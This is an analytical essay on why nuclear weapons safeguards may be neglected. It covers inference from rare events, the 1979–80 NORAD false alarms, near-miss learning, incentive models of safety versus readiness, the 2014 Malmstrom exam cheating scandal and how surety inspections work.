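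They also warn against treating the upper limit as the safe figure. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When the rule of three's upper limit was used as the false alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 percent. With a better estimate based on medical knowledge, it was 5.3 percent. The higher false alarm rate made the disease look less likely, though it had seemed the cautious choice.

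The same mistake could affect military purchases. An official who took 3.7 percent as the present yearly risk of an unauthorized launch would welcome a new control system with an estimated risk of 1 percent. If the true present risk were 1 in 10,000, the new system would multiply the risk by 100.

### Decades without nuclear use

Some scholars think the long record deserves more weight. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises, wars involving nuclear-armed states and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He argues that American fears about the spread and use of nuclear weapons have been out of proportion to the danger and have led to costly and sometimes aggressive policies.

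The numbers partly support this view. If the American force had run a 10 percent risk of an unauthorized launch every year, its chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 1 in 4,600, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The combined record of all nine nuclear states is evidence against even a 1 percent annual risk for each force, because the chance of 500 force-years without an unauthorized launch would then be less than 1 percent.

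But the record is still consistent with risks that few people would accept. With a yearly risk of 0.5 percent per force, there would be about an 8 percent chance of seeing 500 force-years without an unauthorized launch. With nine forces, the same rate would mean a 59 percent chance of at least one unauthorized launch in the next 20 years. These figures assume that all nine forces are equally risky and that the risk has stayed the same since 1945, which is certainly wrong.

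Gavin's evidence is also mostly about deliberate war. If leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons because they fear retaliation or think it is wrong, that is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether a lock would stop a rogue officer. Gavin also concedes that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war", which makes it hard to say whether whatever prevented one still does.

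Officials have put too much trust in such a record before. Weaver names two obstacles to making American weapons safer in the 1950s and 1960s. One was the fear that safety devices would make weapons less reliable. The other was overconfidence. Since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, people could argue that existing practice was good enough.

Decades of work on the weapons themselves give a better reason to think that the risk of an accidental detonation is low today. Participants at a 2012 workshop on American nuclear weapons were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and were far more concerned about command and control and about cyberattacks. Engineers have no equivalent there of the warhead part that reliably melts first in a fire and disables the weapon.

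## How organizations interpret false alarms and near misses

Near misses, in which some safeguards fail but no harm follows, provide some data on safety. They are far more common than accidental detonations or unauthorized launches, so they could reveal a decline in safety even when neither has occurred. But someone has to notice a near miss, record it and treat it as a warning, and people may disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the safeguards work.

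### How a near miss gets lost

A near miss usually leads to a change only after someone reports it, an office classifies it, investigators explain it, and a person with authority orders a remedy. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how information disappears during this process in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

Fear of blame keeps some people from reporting events. Organizations often use the same reports to find hazards and to punish people, so a pilot who admits breaking a rule may be supplying evidence for a penalty. Other events go unreported because of how errors are defined. Air traffic controllers did not report one near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. When two planes came too close, the event went into one database if the controller was responsible and another if the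 pilot was, which made common causes harder to find.

Backup safeguards can hide faults too. If one of a weapon's two safety switches fails and nobody notices, the weapon depends on the other alone, but ordinary operations look the same.

### The test attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario entered the live warning system and appeared as a mass Soviet missile attack on screens in an underground command post in Colorado. The post belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian command that collects data from warning satellites and radars and sends its assessments to other command posts. The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles.

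NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began alert procedures. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call, the third of which brings in the president. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, who received some data directly from the sensors, noticed discrepancies within a minute. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

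Brown wrote that the event caused him "real concern" and that people had made mistakes. But he also called it a "freak incident" in which the systems "worked as designed", and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, summarized his conclusion as "the system has been vindicated". Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a guide to declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulation reached the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

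The tape story blamed one careless person and left out the decision to test software on a computer that also handled real warnings. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, and officials had refused for "lack of funds". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, says the Air Force afterwards built a separate test centre for $16 million. The refusal shows that officials did not fund a fix for a known hazard, but requests for readiness equipment are turned down too, so it doesn't show that they cared less about safety than about readiness.

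Test data was mistaken for real data twice more before the centre opened, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, 1980, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated missile for a real one. The next day, a satellite station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a test and sent out simulated data as a real warning. Staff quickly recognized both errors, and no forces reacted. They had notified everyone involved 72 hours before the second test, so the new precautions helped but did not eliminate the problem. In his letter, dated eight days after the second event, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm.

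### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next failure began on May 28, 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command wrongly showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. Nobody put any forces on alert, and NORAD's technicians started looking for the cause.

They had not found it by June 3, when the display showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. and more 18 seconds later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes what followed. Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, so the bombers could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed an attack too.

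Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

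The cause was the way NORAD checked its communication lines. It constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its own screens looked normal.

The bad chip only partly explains the false alarm, because any fault that changed the zeros in the line check could have looked like an attack. Changing the format of the line check protected against many such faults, whereas replacing the chip would have removed only one.

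On June 6, the false missile warnings recurred and bomber crews started their engines again. The senators write that NORAD had deliberately run the system in the same configuration to reproduce the error. Brown told Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the error had recurred and that a software change made after June 3 had failed to catch it immediately. Both accounts may be true, but the senators describe a successful diagnosis, while Brown describes a fix that failed. Brown later reported that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

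NORAD made several lasting changes. It began sending ordinary test messages over the lines, installed a display of its outgoing warnings, and added software to check that each message matched the data behind it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

The investigation also found that until June 1980 nobody had kept records of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment. The military had counted its conferences about possible missile launches, including 78 in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. But NORAD's spokesmen could only guess that there were two or three false messages a year, so officials could not have known if the number had doubled. By contrast, today's missile testers log every response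 to every test command.

GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false events had continued after the repairs, according to the agency's summary of its testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

Officials also worried that the false alarms could harm readiness. Brown wanted to make sure repeated false alarms would not "cause a real alarm to be ignored", and the senators asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that arrived amid false data. The military therefore had both safety and readiness reasons to fix the warning system. A worn lock that still opens for authorized crews would not affect readiness, so NORAD's response may be a poor guide to how an organization would treat such a lock.

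### The official list of weapon accidents

In 1981, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy published summaries of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Most involved aircraft. Counts differ by source, and Bennett's total, mentioned earlier, is 36.

The list mainly covers events with visible damage, such as crashes, fires and lost bombs, and includes little about how close each weapon came to detonating. The entry on the 1961 crash near Goldsboro describes one bomb as landing by parachute with little damage, but omits that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser cites a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Many of those events were probably minor, but an analyst would need records of many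 minor failures to notice a safeguard getting worse.

The list also doesn't show how many opportunities there were for an accident. American bombers stopped flying routine airborne alert missions with nuclear weapons in 1968, so fewer flights after that could end in a crash with a bomb aboard. A fall in accidents after that year doesn't by itself show that the weapons or their handling had become safer.

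### Why a near miss can feel like a success

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) uses examples from several kinds of organization to examine how people learn from rare events. People can study one event in detail, or imagine what might have happened if it had gone slightly differently. Neither method settles what a near miss means. When a pilot avoids a collision, that is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them.

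Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure.

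In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated space mission. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often. They felt safer, although they had not lowered their estimates of the probability of failure by a corresponding amount.

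In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Leaders may be able to encourage the more cautious view. A study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that the agency recognized near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Other changes at NASA might explain this correlation.

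Some reassurance about the safeguard is reasonable after a near miss, but the estimated risk of disaster can still rise. Suppose an analyst thinks that dangerous events reach the last safeguard in either 1 or 10 percent of years, that the safeguard fails either 1 or 10 percent of the time, and that all four combinations are equally likely. In the first year, an event reaches the safeguard and it holds. The probability that the safeguard has the lower failure rate rises only from 50 to 52 percent, but the probability that dangerous events reach it in 10 percent of years rises from 50 to 91 percent. The analyst's estimate of the yearly risk of disaster should therefore increase by about 60 percent.

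If the analyst had already known how often such events occur, the near miss would have been only slightly reassuring evidence about the safeguard. People can therefore be right to feel safer after a near miss. They are mistaken when they consider only that the last safeguard held and ignore the evidence of danger in the failure of the earlier ones.

Experience without near misses can also mislead people. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) told some participants the odds of each gamble and let others learn them by repeatedly drawing outcomes on a computer. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned from experience.

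Small samples explain part of the effect. Someone who draws seven times from that gamble has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss. Critics attributed most of the effect to small samples, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for sampling. The sampling problem alone is severe for nuclear crews, because no crew has ever experienced an unauthorized launch.

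### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought disagree about what near misses reveal. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Extra safeguards add complexity and may make matters worse.

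High reliability theory is based on studies of organizations that have done dangerous work for years with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Proponents such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts attribute this record to technical skill, close attention to small failures, backups and a high priority on safety.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's collection of nuclear near misses can support either theory, because in each case several things went wrong and something stopped the disaster. Observers still disagree in this way about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably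 close to premature reactions." In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, defence analyst Peter Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that critics exaggerate the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that such errors are not rare and could one day combine.

Sagan similarly noted that a false alarm might have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. For a rough estimate of how often such overlaps might occur, suppose faulty equipment sends three false warnings a year, sensors make 78 suspicious detections a year, as in 1979, and each event lasts ten minutes. If the events are independent, a false warning will overlap with a suspicious detection about once every 110 years. This would not necessarily lead to a launch, since officers would still have other data. But in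 a crisis there might be more missile tests, and officers might be more ready to believe that an attack was under way.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They object that Perrow classed nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, although no accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation. This is weak evidence against Perrow, because the risk could be substantial and still produce a clean record of this length. Their criticism of high reliability theory is stronger. Its proponents chose organizations for their good records, so they could not show that the practices they observed had produced those records. They also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences.

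Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed although its parts had worked as specified. When its legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that the software registered as a landing, so the software shut down the engines too early. The November 1979 false alarm was partly similar, because the warning system reliably sent data about simulated missiles to every command post.

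Researchers would get better evidence by writing down each theory's predictions in advance and then tracking safeguards and faults over many years than by collecting more stories of narrow escapes, which will not settle the argument. The events of 1979 and 1980 offer a little of this better evidence, but some of it supports one theory and some supports another.

| What to track | Normal accident theory predicts | High reliability theory predicts | What happened in 1979–80 |
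|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of safeguards | They cause new trouble | They catch errors | A conference to end the alarm sent up an aircraft, but independent sensors exposed both false attacks |
| Events after a repair | Related failures appear elsewhere | Failures become rarer and milder | Test data passed as real again in March, but staff caught it quickly |
| Attention to small faults | Many remain hidden | Staff report and study them | Nobody had logged equipment errors, but technicians investigated a six-second glitch |

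Researchers would also need to know how often events tested each safeguard and how often several safeguards failed together. Most records of such tests and failures are classified, if they exist.

### Reporting without punishment

Civil aviation has a well-developed method for collecting reports of near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers confidentially report anything they consider dangerous. NASA runs the system, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it. The FAA can still take action against a pilot who reports an unintentional violation, but it will not suspend their licence for it. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can call the person who filed a report for details before removing the names of people and airlines.

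Tamuz credits the system with identifying many hazards. Pooling reports from the whole country lets analysts see patterns that would look like isolated events to a single airline. Some pilots report dangers even when they have broken no rule and do not need the protection.

Analysts can only advise the FAA. They noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance, but their warning did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it changes with people's incentives to report. Since 1986, the FAA has used computers to detect when planes under its control come too close together. These counts are more reliable, but they contain less information about why the planes came too close.

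A nuclear force could combine the two methods, with automatic logs of equipment faults and confidential reports from crews. An office outside the chain of command could protect the people who report, much as NASA does for aviation. But the aviation system excludes intentional violations, so a copy of it would mostly reveal accidents and honest mistakes. It would help much less against an officer planning to misuse a weapon.

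Secrecy would make such a system harder to run. An enemy could exploit a detailed account of how a lock failed, so the military has good reason to classify it. The United States has only three bases for land-based missiles, so removing names might not hide which crew had made a mistake. Nuclear states are also unlikely to share their reports, so each would have only a small sample of rare events.

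Officials can still be frank with one another in secret. In June 1980, Brown promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The public learned of the June 3 and June 6 alarms within weeks, but the May 28 glitch, the first sign of trouble, stayed secret for decades. During that time, outside researchers could not ask why six days had passed between the glitch and the June 3 alarm, which sent crews to their bombers.

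## Why effort follows what is scored

The third step of the argument is that officers put less effort into safeguards when data on safety is scarce, because they earn promotions and budgets for results their superiors can see. The shortage of data would do little harm if they worked just as hard anyway.

### When a measure replaces a goal

Sagan draws an explanation from organization theory in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Large organizations cannot consider everything, so they rely on routines, and their members look for problems mainly in the areas they know from experience, training and current duties. One result is "goal displacement", in which people fixate on a narrow measure of a goal and lose sight of the goal itself. A commander might want crews who can handle launch orders, set an exam to test this, and after some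 years care mainly about the exam results.

Sagan quotes the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who wrote that members of an organization see the world through the categories in its vocabulary and come to treat those categories as facts about the world. An engineer who has spent years recording faults as failures only if they would prevent a launch may stop thinking of a fault that makes a launch too easy as a failure.

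Under this theory, readiness can be neglected too. In the mid-1950s, Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Air Force rules increased the danger by keeping each base's facilities close together to save money on pipelines, utilities and roads. The command changed its plans only after civilian analysts from the RAND Corporation bypassed its officers and briefed senior Air Force leaders. Routine and peacetime cost-saving had displaced readiness. Like a worn safeguard, the bases' weakness was hard to see because the event that would have exposed it had never happened.

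### A model of rewards and noise

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone loses sight of the goal. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study how an employer should reward someone who has several duties when the results of some are hard to measure. Their examples include teachers and builders, but the model also fits a commander rewarding an officer.

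Suppose the officer puts an amount of effort *t* into a task. The commander cannot see *t*, only a score *x*:

x = t + e

Here *e* is random error, which averages zero and has variance σ², so a larger σ² means a noisier score. The officer receives a reward *w*, which could be pay or the prospect of promotion:

w = s + bx

The fixed part is *s*, and *b* is the strength of the incentive, meaning how much the reward rises with each extra point. Two more numbers describe the officer. The first, *r*, measures dislike of risk, and the second, *c*, measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the commander, and work on one task does not affect the burden of another, the best incentive strength is:

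b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

A noisy score makes the officer's reward depend on luck. Officers dislike that and need a higher fixed salary to accept it, so the noisier the score, the less the commander gains by basing rewards on it.

In an invented example with *rc* = 1, a readiness score with a noise of 0.25 has a best incentive of 1/1.25 = 0.8, while a safety score with a noise of 99 has one of 1/100 = 0.01. The commander should therefore reward readiness 80 times as strongly, despite valuing effort on the two tasks equally, and an officer with no other motive would work 80 times as hard on it. The noise of 99 represents a safety record that looks the same for careful and careless officers, since nearly all of them finish the year without an accident.

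### When the tasks compete for hours

A crew has only so many hours, so time spent on one task usually makes the other harder to fit in. Let *t*₁ be effort on readiness and *t*₂ effort on safety, with incentives *b*₁ and *b*₂. One simple way to write the officer's burden, with *r* and *c* both set to 1, is:

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + kt₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the tasks compete. The number *m* is the officer's own motivation, such as pride in the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this too, since people often do some work willingly without a bonus. The officer works on each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which gives:

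t₂ = [(b₂ + m) − k(b₁ + m)] / (1 − k²)

Raising the readiness incentive *b*₁ lowers effort on safety, because *b*₁ has a minus sign in the formula for that effort. The table shows the effect for *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.9.

| Commander's policy | Readiness incentive | Safety incentive | Effort on readiness | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary only | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Incentives that ignore the competition | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
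| Best incentives, given the competition | 0.43 | 0.0095 | 1.16 | 0.33 |

Once the commander accounts for the competition between tasks, both incentives should be weaker, though almost all of the reduction is in the readiness incentive. As *k* approaches 1, meaning the tasks compete completely, the best readiness incentive falls to about 0.01, the same as the best safety incentive.

Sometimes the best policy is to have no incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose job has a measurable part, such as finishing on time, and an unmeasurable part without which the whole job is worthless. In that case a fixed wage is best, even if the builder does not mind risk. A nuclear force is arguably in this position, since no amount of readiness would make up for an accidental nuclear explosion.

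The model describes what a sensible commander would do, so it does not predict neglect by itself. The neglect in the table's second row comes from a commander who overlooks the competition between the tasks, and Sagan's theory helps explain why a commander might overlook it. But a commander who rewards readiness strongly may also be protecting safety in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that constraints can replace rewards when work is hard to measure. One such constraint is the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, which applies whatever the crew's scores are. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, which is a reason to have safety officers whose careers do not depend on readiness.

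### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly proficiency exams. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told reporters that March that officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions (Defense Department, 2014). The cheating was on exams about emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles.

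The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers felt they had to score 100. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that commanders had in some cases decided promotions on these scores alone. Lowther (2015), a member of the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that nobody cheated to pass. The officers wanted perfect scores to advance and avoid punishment.

Perfect scores are a poor way to tell good officers apart. An officer with a 97 percent chance of getting each question right would pass about 99 percent of the tests, but would get perfect scores on all three monthly tests only about 6 percent of the time. Ranking officers this good by perfect scores would therefore mostly reward luck or cheating.

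*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the centre of the exchange. They texted answers from November 2011 to November 2013, and one text included a photograph of a classified answer. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missile officers. The Air Force's main investigation reviewed the cases of 88 officers and found that 79 had sent, received or asked for answers, or had known about the cheating without reporting it.

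The investigators blamed both the officers and a culture in which leaders demanded perfection and tried to eliminate every human error through constant testing and inspection. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) quotes their finding that leaders and crews saw identifying their own errors as "counterproductive". Crews thought the tests had little to do with their duties. According to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigators concluded that no commander had known of the specific cheating, but that leaders had tacitly condoned helping crew members who might otherwise miss a perfect score. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour.

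Retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey, who reviewed the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014), found that missile officers worked hard at crew duty partly to get out of it. Officers with good results could become instructors, which cut their shifts in the launch centres from eight a month to two. The incentive therefore moved high performers away from the job the scores were supposed to measure.

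### What the scores displaced

The cheating at Malmstrom is a clear case of goal displacement. The exams were meant to ensure that crews knew how to handle launch orders, but officers put their scores ahead of learning and honesty. The cheating also made the scores unreliable, because a commander could no longer tell from a perfect score who knew the material. This weakens the first step of the argument, since even plentiful readiness data can mislead when careers depend on them.

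Senior leaders did not see the problem in their other information either. In April 2013, some 17 months after the earliest known messages, a Pentagon advisory group led by Welch described the nuclear force as "professional, disciplined, committed" (Burns, 2014, *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*). The Air Force's top general told colleagues that Welch had found nothing to suggest a larger hidden problem. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident, when they found test material on officers' phones during a drug inquiry.

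The crews may still have been competent. The Air Force ordered missile crews at all three bases to take a new test, and Garamone reports in *ICBM retesting continues, Hagel open to incentives for missileers* that 96 percent of the first 277 passed and 11 failed. These results do not separate out the officers who had cheated, and a written test only partly measures how a crew would perform.

The case also doesn't show that readiness displaced safety. The officers neglected the handling of launch orders, which is closer to readiness than to safety. A crew that knew the procedures badly might also be worse at spotting an invalid order, but no public evidence shows that this happened. Wilson said the cheating had never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk, though he declined to give details about the classified answer. Malmstrom failed a nuclear safety and security inspection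 in August 2013, while the cheating was going on, but the Air Force responded by sending an officer to improve the base's security forces, which suggests that the failure concerned the guards and not the launch crews. To show displacement, a researcher would need to know how crews divided their hours between readiness and safety, and whether that changed when scores began to matter more, but the Air Force has published no such record.

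The scoring system may not fully explain the cheating. Lowther also points to two decades of cuts in money and staff, and to young officers' belief that they were in a dead-end job while the rest of the Air Force fought wars. Wilson thought the cheating would probably not have happened without the four officers at its centre, three of whom were under investigation for drugs. The other two missile bases had the same culture of perfect scores, but investigators found no cheating there. Either that culture was not enough to cause cheating, or the investigators missed it. They questioned crews at the other bases but did not search phones there without a lead from Malmstrom. They did find evidence that instructors at the training base in California had led students to expect help on tests, which is some sign of a wider habit.

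A second case of cheating came to light the same year among Navy instructors at a nuclear propulsion school in Charleston, South Carolina. Welch and Harvey found the same pressure there, because sailors needed the qualification for promotion to chief petty officer. Sailors elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force told them that examiners made tests harder when too many people passed, since high marks could look like a lack of rigour. These exams were about ship reactors, so they are further evidence that high stakes corrupt scores, but not evidence about nuclear weapons safety.

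People will also chase safety scores when their careers depend on them. Welch and Harvey found that the Personnel Reliability Program, which checks whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons, had become largely an exercise in keeping perfect records for inspectors. The Pentagon had already dropped most of the excess paperwork, but the reviewers found no commander who had told staff to stop doing it. Commanders kept it up to protect themselves against inspection findings, and some of the effort spent on the program did not improve safety.

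The Air Force responded at Malmstrom much as the model implies it should, by weakening the reward for what is easy to measure. It first made the exams pass or fail, so that a score of 100 earned no more than a 90. It then replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their certification. Lowther returned a year after the investigation and described rapid change. The evidence was interviews with more than 50 people, which can show whether crews feel less afraid but not whether they have become more skilled.

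### Norms, fear and punishment

Many officers would look after a safeguard with no reward at all, and Welch and Harvey found deep pride and commitment throughout the nuclear forces. In the model, strong enough norms can cancel the effect of poor incentives. If the officer in the table had a motivation of 1.5 for safety work instead of 0.9, effort on safety would be 0.88 even under the lopsided incentives in the second row, more than under a fixed salary.

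The effect of norms depends largely on what they favour. Welch and Harvey describe a commitment to accomplishing the mission "no matter what". They warn that it hid shortages of staff and equipment from senior leaders, who saw only that the required submarines, missiles and bombers were ready. At Malmstrom, loyalty to fellow officers helped the cheating spread.

Fear of catastrophe might also keep people careful without any scores, but only about dangers they notice. Waltz argues that leaders will shrink from risking nuclear disaster, without any fine calculations, because it is so easy to imagine. The argument is more convincing for a president deciding whether to start a war than for an officer deciding how to spend an afternoon. Everyone in a missile wing knows that an accidental launch would be terrible, but they can't tell from that which lock has worn out.

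Severe punishment is a more direct answer to the model, because a rare penalty can still matter if it is large enough. In 2008, for example, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's top civilian and top general after mistakes in handling nuclear weapons and parts. But most penalties go no further than ending a career, so severity can make up for rarity only to a point. Suppose that neglecting a safeguard carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure and dismissal, and that missing a promotion is a tenth as bad as dismissal. An officer who weighed only these two risks would neglect the safeguard whenever doing so lowered the chance of missing the promotion by more than one percentage point.

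Harsh penalties can also make safety problems harder to see. Wilson said that nuclear crews believed any error could end their careers, and that fear of failure kept them from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. Officers who knew about the cheating had a similar reason, besides loyalty, to keep quiet. James said that if even one of them had spoken up, things could have gone very differently.

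## What nuclear safety inspections measure

The US military does look for safety failures. Inspectors visit every nuclear unit, grade how its people handle weapons, and report bad results up the chain of command. Senior officers have lost their jobs over safety lapses. If the grades track the chance of an accident or an unauthorized launch, the military has plenty of data on safety.

### What inspectors check

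The Air Force's main check is the nuclear surety inspection. It assesses whether a unit can safely and reliably store, guard, transport, maintain, load, lock, unlock and employ nuclear weapons, according to the official definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Inspectors also look at tools, buildings, supplies and personnel files.

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported in *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) that a typical inspection of a bomber or missile wing took 65 to 80 inspectors six to eight days. Each wing had an inspection every 18 months and was graded either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Every five years, a team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency outside the military services, inspected the wing alongside the regular inspectors. The Navy inspected each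 submarine crew separately, so 12 to 15 inspectors could finish in three or four days.

Commanders use these inspections to decide whether a unit may work with nuclear weapons, as the Department of Defense's *DoD NWTI System* (1996) explains. But a unit that fails does not automatically lose its certification. The missile wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming failed in December 2008 and stayed certified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A unit that fails must pass a narrower inspection within 90 days, according to the magazine. About 12 inspectors returned to F.E. Warren the next March to check the weak areas, and the wing passed.

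Readiness inspections are a separate programme. For bomber wings in 2008, the two differed as follows.

| | Surety inspection | Readiness inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do people handle weapons correctly? | Can the wing prepare its force to strike in time? |
| Typical task | Move weapons from storage and load one of each type | Arm a full squadron and test crews on nuclear orders |
| Time limit | No | Yes |
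| Interval | 18 months | 36 months |
| 1992 to 1996 | Still required every 18 months | None took place |

The last row counts against the argument that military organizations favour what they can score for readiness. After the Cold War, the Air Force stopped inspecting the nuclear readiness of its bombers for four years while its rules still required safety inspections.

However, the official definition of surety covers reliability as well as safety, so a unit could fail a surety inspection because of a fault that makes a weapon less likely to work. Inspectors also watched crews load weapons with no deadline to meet, although people are probably most tempted to skip a step when they are in a hurry.

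### Screening people and reporting smaller failures

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors and medical staff watch people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as drug use, heavy drinking and negligence, and commanders can suspend their access. The Department of Defense also does not let people who are cleared to learn how to bypass a weapon's safeguards serve on the two-person teams that can get close to one.

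The military can count the people its screening removes, but it can't tell much from that count about how many dangerous people it has stopped. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a weapon, and the screening catches 90 percent of such people but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would remove about 500, and nobody would know whether the dangerous person was one of them.

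The military uses code names for events involving nuclear weapons. A Broken Arrow is an accident, a Bent Spear is a serious incident short of an accident, and a Dull Sword is a lesser safety deficiency. Dull Sword reports are the nuclear forces' closest equivalent to aviation's log of near misses. A rise in them could mean that a safeguard was wearing out or, as in aviation, only that people were reporting more. The Pentagon does not publish regular counts.

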